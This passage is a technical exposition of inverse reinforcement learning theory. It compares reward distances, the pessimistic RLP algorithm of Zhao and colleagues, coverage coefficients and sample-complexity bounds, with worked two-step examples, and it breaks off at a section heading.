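The ordinary distance between two lists of reward values is a flawed measure of closeness. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that multiplying a reward by a positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies.

Lazzati and colleagues deal with scale by dividing by $M$, the largest absolute value of any entry in either reward. Their simpler distance adds up the worst error at each step:

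$$d_\infty(r,\hat r)=\frac1M\sum_h\max_{s,a}|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)|.$$

Their other distance treats covered and uncovered pairs differently. Write $\rho^b_h$ for the behaviour policy's visitation distribution at step $h$. Then

$$d(r,\hat r)=\frac1M\sum_h\Big(\sum_{s,a}\rho^b_h(s,a)\,|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)|+\max_{(s,a):\,\rho^b_h(s,a)=0}|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)|\Big).$$

On covered pairs, $d$ averages the error according to how often the data visit each pair. On uncovered pairs, it takes the worst error.

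Multiplying both rewards by the same number leaves both distances unchanged, so an error of 0.1 means the same thing in any units. The division doesn't fully remove the scale ambiguity, because a reward and its double are still a nonzero distance apart. It also means the triangle inequality holds only in a relaxed form.

The two distances are related by

$$d(r,\hat r)\ \le\ 2\,d_\infty(r,\hat r)\ \le\ \frac{2}{\rho_{\min}}\,d(r,\hat r),$$

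where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest positive visitation probability in the data. The left half holds because neither an average nor a maximum over some of the pairs can exceed the maximum over all of them. For the right half, consider the pair with the worst error at some step. If the data cover it, it has a weight of at least $\rho_{\min}$ in $d$, and if they don't, $d$ counts its error in full.

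Their Proposition 4.2 uses these distances to bound the loss from planning with $\hat r$. For any policy that is optimal under $\hat r$, the loss under $r$ in any state and at any step, divided by $M$, is at most $2d_\infty(r,\hat r)$, and so at most $2d(r,\hat r)/\rho_{\min}$. The factor of 2 arises because the estimate can both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent chooses.

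The bound in terms of $d$ can be very weak. Suppose the behaviour policy plays $b$ in $s_0$ once in a thousand runs, and the estimate again puts the reward for $b$ at 2 instead of −1. Here $M$ is 2, so $d$ is only $0.001\times 3/2 = 0.0015$, but the planner still plays $b$ and loses 1. Dividing by $\rho_{\min}=0.001$ raises the bound to 3, which is correct but not very informative.

The alternative is to make every entry of the estimated reward accurate, as Metelli and colleagues do in their 2023 analysis with a simulator. They prove that accurate entries give accurate optimal Q-functions and near-optimal plans, with an error that grows only linearly with the horizon. This requirement is reasonable with a simulator because the learner can keep querying the worst-estimated state-action pair until the estimate is good enough.

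A learner with a fixed dataset cannot choose which state-action pairs to sample. If the behaviour policy reaches a pair once in 10,000 runs, collecting 100 observations of it takes about a million runs. If the policy never reaches the pair, no number of runs is enough. Metelli and colleagues acknowledge that requiring accuracy in every entry of the reward is not viable when a learner can only collect whole runs, because some states may be almost unreachable. Planning also does not need that much accuracy. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that errors in a hard-to-reach state have little effect on how well the resulting policy performs.

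Lazzati and colleagues can still take a maximum over uncovered state-action pairs because they estimate sub-feasible and super-feasible sets instead of the feasible set itself. These sets already allow for every environment consistent with the covered data, so missing observations of uncovered pairs cause no error in them.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, keep the original feasible set, with the expert optimal in every state, and weaken the distance instead. They choose a policy $\pi$ and compare the values that the two rewards give it, in the states it visits:

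$$d^\pi(r,\hat r)=\max_h\ \sum_s\rho^\pi_h(s)\,\big|V^\pi_h(s;r)-V^\pi_h(s;\hat r)\big|,$$

where $\rho^\pi_h(s)$ is the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$. If $\pi$ never randomises, this distance is zero exactly when the two rewards agree on every pair that $\pi$ visits. Taking the largest $d^\pi$ over all policies gives a stricter distance, $d^{\text{all}}$, which suits a learner who can explore. With a fixed dataset, the realistic goal is a small $d^\pi$ for a policy that the data cover well.

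### Accurate on one path and never too high

With the reward for $b$ raised, $d^\pi$ along the expert's path is 0, so a small $d^\pi$ alone can't guarantee a good plan. Zhao and colleagues add a second condition, entry-wise monotonicity, which requires $\hat r_h(s,a)\le r_h(s,a)$ for every state, action and step.

Their Proposition 3.3 combines the two. Let $\pi$ be a policy whose return under $r$ is within $\bar\epsilon$ of the best possible, and suppose that $d^\pi(r,\hat r)\le\epsilon$ and that $\hat r$ is nowhere above $r$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the agent's plan, with a return under $\hat r$ within $\epsilon'$ of the best possible. To bound the agent's loss under the true reward, split it into four differences, writing $J^*(r)$ for the best possible return under $r$:

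$$\begin{aligned}J^*(r)-J(\hat\pi;r)=\ &[J^*(r)-J(\pi;r)]+[J(\pi;r)-J(\pi;\hat r)]\\&+[J(\pi;\hat r)-J(\hat\pi;\hat r)]+[J(\hat\pi;\hat r)-J(\hat\pi;r)].\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is at most $\bar\epsilon$ because $\pi$ is nearly optimal. The second is at most $\epsilon$ because the estimate is accurate along $\pi$, and the third is at most $\epsilon'$ because no policy does much better than $\hat\pi$ under the estimate. The last is zero or less because the estimate is never too high. The loss is therefore at most $\epsilon+\epsilon'+\bar\epsilon$. Zhao and colleagues state the bound with $2\bar\epsilon$ because their proof uses the near-optimality of $\pi$ twice, but using it once is enough.

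This result suits inverse reinforcement learning particularly well because the expert is optimal under every feasible reward. The observer can therefore take $\pi$ to be the expert's policy, which makes $\bar\epsilon$ zero. The estimated reward then has to be accurate only where the expert goes. Elsewhere it can be too low but not too high.

The table applies this to five estimates of reward A, with $\pi$ as the expert's policy. The last column gives the loss under A.

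| Estimate | $d^\pi$ | $d_\infty$ | Too high anywhere? | Planner's first action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ in $s_0$ raised from −1 to 2 | 0 | 1.5 | Yes | $b$ | 1 |
| $b$ in $s_0$ raised from −1 to −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | $a$ | 0 |
| $b$ in $s_0$ lowered from −1 to −5 | 0 | 0.8 | No | $a$ | 0 |
| $a$ in $s_0$ lowered from 0 to −5 | 5 | 1 | No | $b$ | 1 |
| Every entry doubled | 0 | 1 | No | $a$ | 0 |

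Lowering the reward for $b$ to −5 is a bigger error than raising it to 2, but it causes no loss, because the agent shouldn't play $b$ in the first place. Lowering the reward for $a$ satisfies monotonicity but still causes a loss, because it underestimates the value of the expert's path. The estimates in the last two rows have the same $d_\infty$, but planning with one gives a suboptimal policy, while the other ranks every policy correctly.

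Zhao and colleagues write that monotonicity is necessary for their bound and compare it to pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, but "necessary" is a little strong. Accuracy along $\pi$ is not enough without some further condition, as the top row shows, but the estimate in the second row breaks monotonicity and does no harm. The proof only requires that the estimate not overvalue the policy the agent ends up choosing. If no entry is too high by more than $\eta$, the last bracket is at most $H\eta$, so small overestimates cause only small losses. Since the observer usually can't tell in advance which policy the agent will choose, the simplest safeguard is to keep every entry low, which Zhao and colleagues do by subtracting a penalty that grows as the data get thinner.

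The guarantee also assumes that the plan is nearly optimal for $\hat r$ in the real environment, which an observer with only recordings doesn't fully know. A low enough reward estimate can sometimes make up for this missing knowledge. With the reward for $b$ at −5, the agent can reject $b$ without knowing whether it leads to $L$ or $R$, because neither state is worth more than 0. With the reward at −0.5, it can still reject $b$, but only because $R$ is worth 0 under A. If $R$ were worth 1, the agent would need to know where $b$ leads.

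### Comparing whole sets

An observer who estimates a set of rewards needs a distance between sets. The usual choice is the Hausdorff distance, which underlies the two-way requirement that Metelli and colleagues set in 2023 and can be built on any distance $c$ between single rewards. Let

$$D(X\to Y)=\sup_{x\in X}\ \inf_{y\in Y}\,c(x,y)$$

be the distance from the worst-placed reward in a set $X$ to its nearest neighbour in a set $Y$. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of $D(\mathcal R\to\widehat{\mathcal R})$ and $D(\widehat{\mathcal R}\to\mathcal R)$. Lindner and colleagues compare the two directions to recall and precision. An estimate containing only the zero reward has perfect precision, since the zero reward is always feasible, but misses everything else. An estimate containing every possible reward has perfect recall and excludes nothing.

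The Hausdorff distance allows each reward to choose its own neighbour, and Zhao and colleagues take that freedom away. They use the reward mapping, which generates the feasible rewards from two ingredients. One is a value $V_h(s)$ for each state and step, with $V_{H+1}=0$. The other is a number $A_h(s,a)\ge 0$ for each action, which is the loss from choosing it when the expert doesn't. The reward is then

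$$r_h(s,a)=-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb 1\{\text{the expert never plays } a \text{ in } s\}+V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s').$$

Every reward that this formula produces is feasible in the original sense. If $V$ and $A$ are bounded by the number of steps remaining, the formula produces every feasible reward with entries between −1 and 1, along with some that have larger entries. The value function acts as a potential, so it changes how the reward is distributed across states and steps without changing which policies are optimal.

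Substituting the estimated transition probabilities and expert policy gives an estimated mapping from $(V,A)$ to rewards. Zhao and colleagues use $d^\pi$ to measure the distance between the true and estimated rewards at the same $(V,A)$, then take the worst case over all $(V,A)$, or over a subset that interests the observer. For any given distance between rewards, the worst case over all $(V,A)$ is at least as large as the Hausdorff distance between the two reward sets, because the Hausdorff distance uses the nearest reward in the other set, which is at least as close as the one with the same parameters.

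The distance with matched parameters can be strictly larger than the Hausdorff distance. Zhao and colleagues give an example where the distance between rewards depends on a single entry, for an action whose estimated next state is wrong. The estimated mapping can produce any value of that entry that the true mapping can, by using a different $V$. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 0, while the distance with matched parameters is at least one half.

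Matching parameters matters when an observer must pick one reward from the estimated set. A small Hausdorff distance guarantees that some feasible reward is close to the one picked, but not that the same selection criterion would have picked that reward from the true set. Metelli and colleagues list the connection between the distance and the selection criterion as an open question. With matched parameters, an observer who picks $(V,A)$ knows which feasible reward the estimate approximates.

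That reward may still not be the expert's. If the observer picks $A=0$, every policy is optimal under the resulting reward, so an agent could plan perfectly and behave nothing like the expert. Proposition 3.3 guarantees a good plan for the feasible reward being approximated, which is the expert's reward only if the observer happened to pick the expert's $(V,A)$.

### When two errors cancel

Lindner and colleagues use a different criterion for a learner who can explore. Roughly, they measure how much an agent loses, under a feasible reward in the real environment, if it follows a policy that is optimal for an estimated reward in the estimated environment. Each feasible reward must have an estimated reward for which this loss is small, and vice versa, as with the Hausdorff distance. However, Zhao and colleagues prove that this criterion gives a distance of 0 whenever the estimate of the expert's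 policy is right, however wrong the transition probabilities are.

Under a reward built from $(V,A)$, a policy is optimal in every state exactly when it never takes an action that has positive $A$ and that the expert never takes. This condition doesn't involve the transition probabilities, so two environments with the same expert policy have the same optimal policies for each $(V,A)$, provided each environment's reward is built with its own transition probabilities.

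In their counterexample, every action leads to state 1 in the real environment and to state 2 in the estimated one. They set $A=0$, with $V$ equal to 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. With two steps, starting in state 1, the true reward is 0 and then 1, and the estimated reward is 1 at both steps. The value is 1 under the true reward and 2 under the estimated one, so their own distance is 1, while Lindner and colleagues' distance is 0. With $H$ steps, the gap between the values is $H-1$.

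This case separates the two distances, but the error does not harm a planner, because neither reward depends on the action and every policy earns the same amount. In the two-step process, an error can do harm. Suppose the observer estimates that $b$ leads from $s_0$ to $L$, when it really leads to $R$. Let $V$ be 0 in $s_0$ and $L$ and 1 in $R$, and let $A$ be 0.5 for $b$ in $s_0$. The true reward for $b$ is $-0.5-1=-1.5$, and the estimated reward is $-0.5$. An agent that plans in the real environment with the estimated reward expects $-0.5+1=0.5$ from $b$ and 0 from $a$, so it plays $b$ and gets $-0.5$ under the true reward. The criterion of Lindner and colleagues is still 0.

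Their criterion is right for an agent that uses the estimated reward with the estimated environment. That agent thinks $b$ leads to $L$, calculates a return of −0.5 and plays $a$, because the error in the reward offsets the error in the environment. But it could have done as well by copying the expert. The main reason to infer a reward is to use it with a better model of the environment or in a new environment, where the errors no longer cancel.

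### Small average error, large loss

In practice, people often judge a learned reward by its average error on data like those it came from. The loss from planning with it depends on a different average. Let $\pi^*$ be optimal under $r$ and $\hat\pi$ optimal under $\hat r$. Lindner and colleagues prove a version of

$$J(\pi^*;r)-J(\hat\pi;r)\ \le\ \sum_h\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho^{\pi^*}_h(s,a)-\rho^{\hat\pi}_h(s,a)\big)\big(r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)\big).$$

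The right-hand side is the loss minus the value it would take with $\hat r$ alone in the last bracket. That value is zero or less because $\hat\pi$ is the better policy under $\hat r$, so subtracting it cannot lower the total.

This inequality depends on underestimates of the reward where the best policy goes and overestimates where the planner's policy goes, not on errors where the behaviour policy goes. Planning tends to send the agent towards overestimates. In the earlier example, the behaviour policy plays $b$ once in a thousand runs, and the average reward error is 0.003 per run. If it played $b$ once in a million runs, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the agent would still lose 1. No threshold on the average error rules out this loss unless there is also a limit on how much more often the planner's policy visits a state-action pair than the behaviour policy does.

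Large errors can also be harmless, as with the doubled reward in the table. Researchers have therefore looked for distances that track regret, the return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes a distance called EPIC and proves that a function of the EPIC distance between two rewards bounds the regret from using the optimal policy for one under the other.

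*STARC* (2023) requires a distance between rewards to bound regret from both above and below, so that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret. This regret is the worst case over all policy changes that do not lower the return under the estimated reward, including changes that stop well short of the optimum. The paper presents a family of distances with this property and proves that any other such distance agrees with them up to constant factors.

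This is a stricter standard than planning needs, and a deliberately low estimate can fail it. For example, under the estimate that lowers $b$ in $s_0$ to −5, an agent that always plays $b$ in $s_0$ and then $a$ in $R$ has a return of −5, compared with −1 under A. If it switches to choosing between $a$ and $b$ at random in $s_0$ and always playing $b$ afterwards, its return rises to −3.5 under the estimate but falls to −1.5 under A. An agent that fully optimises the estimate loses nothing, but one that stops here does worse than when it started. Lowering the reward for poorly covered actions protects the final plan but can make the ranking of mediocre plans less accurate.

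Distances that closely track regret are also hard to use offline, because regret depends on the environment. Suppose the true reward is "prize in $L$" and the estimate is reward D, which subtracts 0.5 for playing $b$ in $s_0$ and makes $R$ worth 2. Planning with D gives a regret of 1 if $b$ leads to $R$ and 0 if $b$ leads to $L$. An observer who has never seen anyone play $b$ therefore can't tell how much the difference between the two rewards matters, even if they know both rewards exactly.

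The experimental evidence on this mismatch comes from a related problem, learning rewards from human feedback and preferences. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues observe that much of this work aims for good final performance from an agent trained alongside the reward, and often doesn't check whether the reward captures the intended behaviour. They used learned rewards to train new policies from a random start, in small tabular problems and continuous control tasks, and found cases where this failed. One plausible explanation is that a new policy visits situations during training where nobody had corrected the reward. The problem is harder offline, because no later feedback can correct an overestimate.

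## How much data coverage does a pessimistic reward estimate need?

Zhao and colleagues guard against overestimated rewards with an algorithm called Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP). It estimates the whole reward mapping and lowers each estimate where there is little data. With high probability, no estimated reward is too high, and the rewards are accurate along any policy that the data cover well. The number of recordings needed depends on how well they cover that policy.

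### Recordings and expert feedback

RLP uses a dataset of $K$ episodes, which are runs of the process in which a behaviour policy $\pi^b$ chooses the actions. For each step, the dataset contains the state, the action taken and feedback from the expert. The expert either names an action they would take in that state or says whether they ever take the recorded action there. A driving instructor, for example, could say what they would have done at each junction, or say whether they approve of each of the learner's choices.

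If the expert produced the recordings, the actions already contain this feedback. Otherwise the requirement is demanding, because the expert has to say what they would do in every recorded state, including states they would never have entered. In the two-step example, this includes $R$. Most records of people's choices don't include such statements.

When the expert randomises, feedback that names the expert's actions is also likely to miss those the expert takes very rarely. For this form of feedback, Zhao and colleagues therefore assume that every action the expert ever takes in a state has probability at least $\Delta$ there. They don't need this assumption for yes-or-no feedback, because a single answer establishes whether the expert ever takes the recorded action in that state.

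### Generating every feasible reward

RLP estimates the reward mapping itself. The observer supplies a value function $V$ and losses $A$, and the estimated mapping returns a reward.

Lemma 2.2 in the paper justifies treating the mapping as a stand-in for the feasible reward set. Write $\mathcal R^\star$ for all the rewards that the mapping generates, and $\mathcal R_{[-B,B]}$ for the feasible rewards with entries between $-B$ and $B$. Then

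$$\mathcal R_{[-1,1]}\ \subseteq\ \mathcal R^\star\ \subseteq\ \mathcal R_{[-3H,3H]}.$$

To prove the left half, we take a feasible reward and let $V$ be the expert's value function and $A$ be what the agent loses by taking each action the expert doesn't take. The Bellman equations then imply that the mapping returns the original reward. For the right half, we already know that the mapping generates only feasible rewards. Each entry combines one loss and two values, none larger than $H$, so the limit is $3H$.

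The left half needs a small repair because Zhao and colleagues limit $A_h(s,a)$ to the number of steps remaining, which is too tight. In the last step of the two-step example, a reward of 1 for $a$ in $L$ and −1 for $b$ is feasible and has entries between −1 and 1. The mapping produces this reward only if the loss for $b$ is 2, but the limit is 1 because only one step remains. Allowing losses up to twice the number of steps remaining fixes this. The limit on the right then becomes $4H$, and the sample bounds below change only by constants.

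### How RLP builds the estimate

For each step, state and action, RLP counts the recorded visits and estimates the transition probabilities $\hat p_h(s'|s,a)$ as the fraction of visits that led to each next state. If nobody tried the action, the estimated probabilities are all zero. RLP also lists the actions that the feedback attributes to the expert in each state. It then puts these estimates into the reward mapping and subtracts a penalty $b_h(s,a)$:

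$$\hat r_h(s,a)=-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb 1\{a\text{ is not on the list for }s\}+V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}\hat p_h(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s')-b_h(s,a).$$

The size of the penalty depends on $n$, the number of recorded visits to the pair at that step (or 1 if there were none):

$$b_h(s,a)=C\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\iota\log\mathcal N}{n}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(V_{h+1})}+\frac{H\iota\log\mathcal N}{n}+\frac{\epsilon}{H}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\iota\log\mathcal N}{n}}\right),\ H\right\}.$$

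Here $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(V_{h+1})$ is the variance of the next state's value in the estimated model, and $\epsilon$ is the error the observer will tolerate. The term $\iota$ is $\log(HSA/\delta)$, where $A$ is the number of actions, and $C$ is a constant that is the same for every problem.

The first two terms come from Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can be from the true average and gives a tighter bound when the variance is small. If an action always leads to the same state, the variance is zero and the main part of the penalty shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The penalty is capped because a wrong transition estimate can change the expected next value only by an amount proportional to $H$. A state-action pair with no data gets the full cap.

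$\mathcal N$ appears because the penalty must be large enough for every $V$ the observer might choose. There are infinitely many, so the proof uses a finite grid of value functions such that each $V$ is within $\epsilon/H$ of some grid point. The covering number $\mathcal N$ is the number of grid points needed at a single step, and the term with $\epsilon/H$ accounts for the distance from $V$ to the grid. A value function has one number per state, so $\mathcal N$ grows exponentially with the number of states $S$, and $\log\mathcal N$ grows roughly in proportion to $S$. An observer who cares only about, say, 1,000 candidate rewards can replace $\log\mathcal N$ with $\log 1000$, about 7.

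### Why the estimate is never too high

The true and estimated rewards for the same $(V,A)$ differ in the expert behavior and transition probabilities they use, and in the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the estimated reward never exceeds the true one.

The feedback includes only actions that the expert takes, so the only mistake RLP can make in listing the expert's actions is to miss one. It then subtracts a loss $A_h(s,a)$ that the true mapping doesn't subtract, which lowers the estimate. The transition error could raise or lower the estimate, but with probability at least $1-\delta$ it is no larger than the penalty for every state, action, step and $V$ at once, so subtracting the penalty at least cancels any increase.

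This argument requires no data coverage, because entry-wise monotonicity holds whether a state-action pair has thousands of visits or none. Coverage only determines how far below the truth the estimate is.

Reward B from the two-step example shows the effect. The mapping generates it from values of 1 in $s_0$ and $L$ and 0 in $R$, with losses of 0.5 for $b$ in $s_0$ and 1 for $b$ in $L$. Suppose a varied behaviour policy plays $a$ with probability 0.9 in $s_0$ and $L$, and 0.5 in $R$. The table compares 100 runs of the expert with 100 runs of this policy, whose visit counts are set to their expected values. To simplify the arithmetic, the penalty is $2/n$, capped at 2, and leaves out constants, logarithms and the allowance for the grid.

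| Pair | True reward | Visits, varied policy | Estimate | Visits, expert | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(s_0,a)$ | 0 | 90 | −0.02 | 100 | −0.02 |
| $(s_0,b)$ | 0.5 | 10 | 0.30 | 0 | −1.50 |
| $(L,a)$ | 1 | 81 | 0.98 | 100 | 0.98 |
| $(L,b)$ | 0 | 9 | −0.22 | 0 | −2.00 |
| $(R,a)$ | 0 | 5 | −0.40 | 0 | −2.00 |
| $(R,b)$ | 0 | 5 | −0.40 | 0 | −2.00 |

With the varied data, the estimate still gives $b$ a higher immediate reward than $a$ in $s_0$, as the true reward does. With only the expert's recordings, the estimate instead gives the highest immediate reward to the expert's action in both states that the expert visits, as Lazzati and colleagues proved for certifiable rewards. More recordings of the expert won't change this, because the four unvisited pairs keep the full penalty.

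The last two columns also show how RLP can have a guarantee when the feasible reward set can't be learned from such data. If $b$ led to $L$ instead of $R$, the same $(V,A)$ would give $b$ a true reward of −0.5 instead of 0.5. The recordings can't distinguish these cases, but RLP's estimate of −1.5 is below both rewards, and its accuracy guarantee excludes policies that play $b$.

### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

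The penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner must find a good policy from a fixed dataset, which usually includes rewards, without collecting more data. An action with few observations may look better than it is, so a pessimistic learner penalises such actions, and its policy tends to stay close to the data. Zhao and colleagues build on work that includes Jin, Yang and Wang's *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* and Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues' *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, both from 2021.

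Pessimism reduces how much of the environment the data must cover. Uehara and Sun's *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) compares the conditions that different methods need. Fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of the Q-function from the data, needs full coverage, meaning that for every policy, the ratio of how often the policy visits a state-action pair to how often the pair appears in the data must be bounded. Pessimistic methods need this bound for only one good policy, which they can then match or nearly match. Uehara and Sun credit Rashidinejad and colleagues with a result of this kind for processes with finitely many states and actions. They also note that Jin and colleagues' original analysis, for processes with a linear structure, assumed full coverage, but that a later argument extends it to partial coverage.

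Full coverage is a strong requirement because the data must include everything that any policy might do. Uehara and Sun point out that finding a policy that explores this widely is itself hard in large environments.

Unlike in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues' data contain no rewards, and they want a guarantee for every reward that the mapping can generate. They therefore need one penalty argument that works for all these rewards at once. The expert's policy is the obvious one for the data to cover, because the planning guarantee from the previous section needs an accurate estimate only along the expert's path.

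### Measuring coverage

Let $\pi^{\text{eval}}$ be the evaluation policy, the one along which the observer wants the reward to be accurate. It satisfies single-policy concentrability with coefficient $C^\star$ if

$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_h\sum_{s,a}\frac{\rho_h^{\text{eval}}(s,a)}{\rho_h^b(s,a)}\ \le\ C^\star,$$

where $\rho_h^{\text{eval}}$ and $\rho_h^b$ are the visitation distributions of the evaluation policy and the behaviour policy, and $0/0$ counts as 0. Each ratio measures how much more often the evaluation policy visits a pair than the data do. Pairs that the evaluation policy never visits don't contribute, however poorly the data cover them.

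In the two-step example, $H=2$ and $S=3$, so the sum is divided by 6. With the varied behaviour policy from the table, the data visit $(s_0,a)$ with probability 0.9 and $(L,a)$ with probability $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. The expert always visits both. The expert's coefficient is therefore

$$\frac16\left(\frac1{0.9}+\frac1{0.81}\right)\approx0.39.$$

Now take the policy that plays $b$ in $s_0$ and then $a$ in $R$. The data visit these pairs with probabilities 0.1 and $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, which gives

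$$\frac16\left(\frac1{0.1}+\frac1{0.05}\right)=5.$$

If the only data are the expert's recordings, the first denominator is 0 and the coefficient is infinite. The theorem then gives no accuracy guarantee along this policy, however many recordings there are.

Rashidinejad and colleagues, and some other offline reinforcement learning researchers, limit the largest ratio instead of the average. The largest ratio is 20 for "$b$, then $a$". A limit on the average is easier to satisfy when one or two pairs are much harder to reach than the rest.

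The coefficient can be below 1 because it is divided by $HS$, which counts every combination of step and state, including those that the policy doesn't reach. A value below 1 doesn't mean that the data cover the expert's path better than the expert's own recordings would. For those recordings, every visited pair has a ratio of 1. If the expert never randomises, the coefficient is the fraction of step-state combinations that the expert visits, so it is at most 1. Zhao and colleagues use 1 for this case. That is safe for an expert who never randomises, but one who does may take several actions in the same state, and the coefficient can then be as large as the number of actions.

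### How many recordings are enough

Theorem 4.3 gives the general guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $(V,A)$ the observer is interested in, RLP's estimate is nowhere too high and its distance $d^\pi$ from the true reward along the evaluation policy is at most $\epsilon$, provided that

$$K\ \ge\ \widetilde O\left(\frac{H^4SC^\star\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^2SC^\star\eta}{\epsilon}\right).$$

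The symbol $\widetilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The second term matters only if the expert names actions, in which case $\eta=1/\Delta$. This term matters less as the target error shrinks.

The first term follows from adding up penalties. The data visit a pair about $K\rho_h^b$ times, so its penalty is roughly $H\sqrt{\log\mathcal N/(K\rho_h^b)}$ at most. The error along the evaluation policy is proportional to the sum of these penalties, weighted by how often that policy visits each pair. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

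$$\sum_h\sum_{s,a}\rho_h^{\text{eval}}\,H\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal N}{K\rho_h^b}}\ \le\ H\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal N}{K}}\,\sqrt{\sum_h\sum_{s,a}\frac{\rho_h^{\text{eval}}}{\rho_h^b}}\,\sqrt{\sum_h\sum_{s,a}\rho_h^{\text{eval}}}.$$

The middle square root is at most $\sqrt{HSC^\star}$ and the last is $\sqrt H$, so the whole expression is at most $\sqrt{H^4SC^\star\log\mathcal N/K}$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $K$ gives the first term. The required number of episodes is therefore proportional to the coefficient. With the varied data, reaching the same accuracy along "$b$, then $a$" takes about 13 times as many episodes as along the expert's path.

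Theorem 4.4 improves the bound when the evaluation policy is the expert's and all the rewards under consideration have entries between −1 and 1:

$$K\ \ge\ \widetilde O\left(\frac{H^3SC^\star\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^2SC^\star(A+H\log\mathcal N)}{\epsilon}\right).$$

The saved factor of $H$ comes from the variance term in the penalty. Because $V$ is the expert's value function, the variances of the next state's value along the expert's path add up to the variance of the expert's total reward, which is at most $H^2$. Bounding the variance by $H^2$ separately at each of the $H$ steps would give $H^3$. The $H^2$ bound doesn't extend to other policies this way because $V$ is not their value function.

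This theorem also drops the assumption about $\Delta$. RLP might still miss an action that the expert takes very rarely, but the mistake has little effect on the expert's average return.

### What the bound looks like in numbers

Suppose the only data are the expert's recordings, with $H=10$ steps, $S=80$ states, $C^\star=1$ and $\log\mathcal N=S$. The rewards are between −1 and 1, so returns are between −10 and 10, and an error of 1 is 5% of that range. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term of Theorem 4.4 is

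$$\frac{10^3\times80\times80}{1^2}=6.4\text{ million episodes}.$$

An error of 0.1 would take 640 million. At an error of 1 with 4 actions, the second term is also about 6.4 million, so the total is close to 13 million.

This worst-case bound has to hold for every process of this size and every reward that meets the conditions, so it doesn't estimate how many recordings a particular problem needs. It also leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so collecting that many recordings may not be enough. The logarithms alone would multiply the bound by nearly 60 at 99% confidence.

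Real problems may be much easier. If every action has only one possible outcome and the expert never randomises, the expert visits only one state per step, so the coefficient is 1/80 and the main term falls to 80,000. That is still far more recordings than an observer who knows that outcomes are certain would need, because a single recording shows the whole path. RLP doesn't use such knowledge. Considering fewer rewards also reduces the main term. For a list of 1,000 candidate rewards with $C^\star=1$, it is about 550,000 instead of 6.4 million.

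The bound is more useful for showing what determines how much data is needed. Doubling the horizon multiplies the main term by eight, and halving the error multiplies it by four. Collecting ten times as many recordings from the same behaviour policy reduces the error by a factor of about three, but it does not help with a policy whose coefficient is infinite. Zhao and colleagues leave empirical tests for future work.

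### Could another algorithm need less?

Theorem 4.5 gives a lower bound. Any algorithm that achieves an error of $\epsilon$ along the evaluation policy, for the whole reward mapping and with probability at least 2/3, needs on some problems at least

$$K\ \ge\ \Omega\left(\frac{H^2SC^\star\min\{S,A\}}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes, where $\Omega$ hides a constant. The proof adapts the hidden patterns that Metelli and colleagues used for a learner with a simulator, placing one in the next-state probabilities of a single action. The agent then stays in the state it reaches for about $H$ steps, so small errors in the probabilities have a large effect on the return.

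Identifying the pattern takes on the order of $H^2S/\epsilon^2$ observations of that action. The behaviour policy spreads its visits over $\min\{S,A\}$ states and then plays the relevant action once in every $C^\star$ visits, so it gets one useful observation per $C^\star\min\{S,A\}$ episodes. Multiplying the two gives the bound, which is on the order of $C^\star H^2S\min\{S,A\}/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

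For the whole mapping, the upper bound in Theorem 4.3 is $H^4S^2C^\star/\epsilon^2$ up to logarithms. The upper and lower bounds scale the same way with $C^\star$ and $\epsilon$, and with $S$ if there are at least as many actions as states. The upper bound is larger by a factor of $H^2$, and by a further factor of $S/A$ when there are more states than actions, which is common. For 10 steps, 80 states and 4 actions, it is about 2,000 times the lower bound, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a better construction could replace $\min\{S,A\}$ with $S$ in the lower bound.

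The lower bound doesn't determine how many recordings of the expert are necessary when no other data is available. Its formal version requires $C^\star\ge2$, but an expert who never randomises has a coefficient of at most 1 for their own recordings. The hard problems also use an evaluation policy that differs from the expert's. The formal version covers only errors up to $(H-2)/1024$, which is about 0.008 for 10 steps, so it doesn't apply to the example with an error of 1.

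Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is "not much harder" than standard reinforcement learning in a certain sense, because their bound resembles the one for offline reinforcement learning apart from the factor $\log\mathcal N$. But that factor can be as large as $S$, and the lower bound shows that some of it is unavoidable when the goal is to recover every feasible reward.

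Lazzati and colleagues quote the same upper bound for the whole mapping. They also mention two other papers from 2023, by Yue and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, that use pessimism in inverse reinforcement learning but in different settings. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) changes what the observer tries to learn instead of tightening this bound. It gives each reward a score, where zero means the reward is feasible, and shows that under partial coverage the score in the true environment isn't a reasonable target. It then uses versions of the score that account for the uncovered transitions.

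### If the learner can explore

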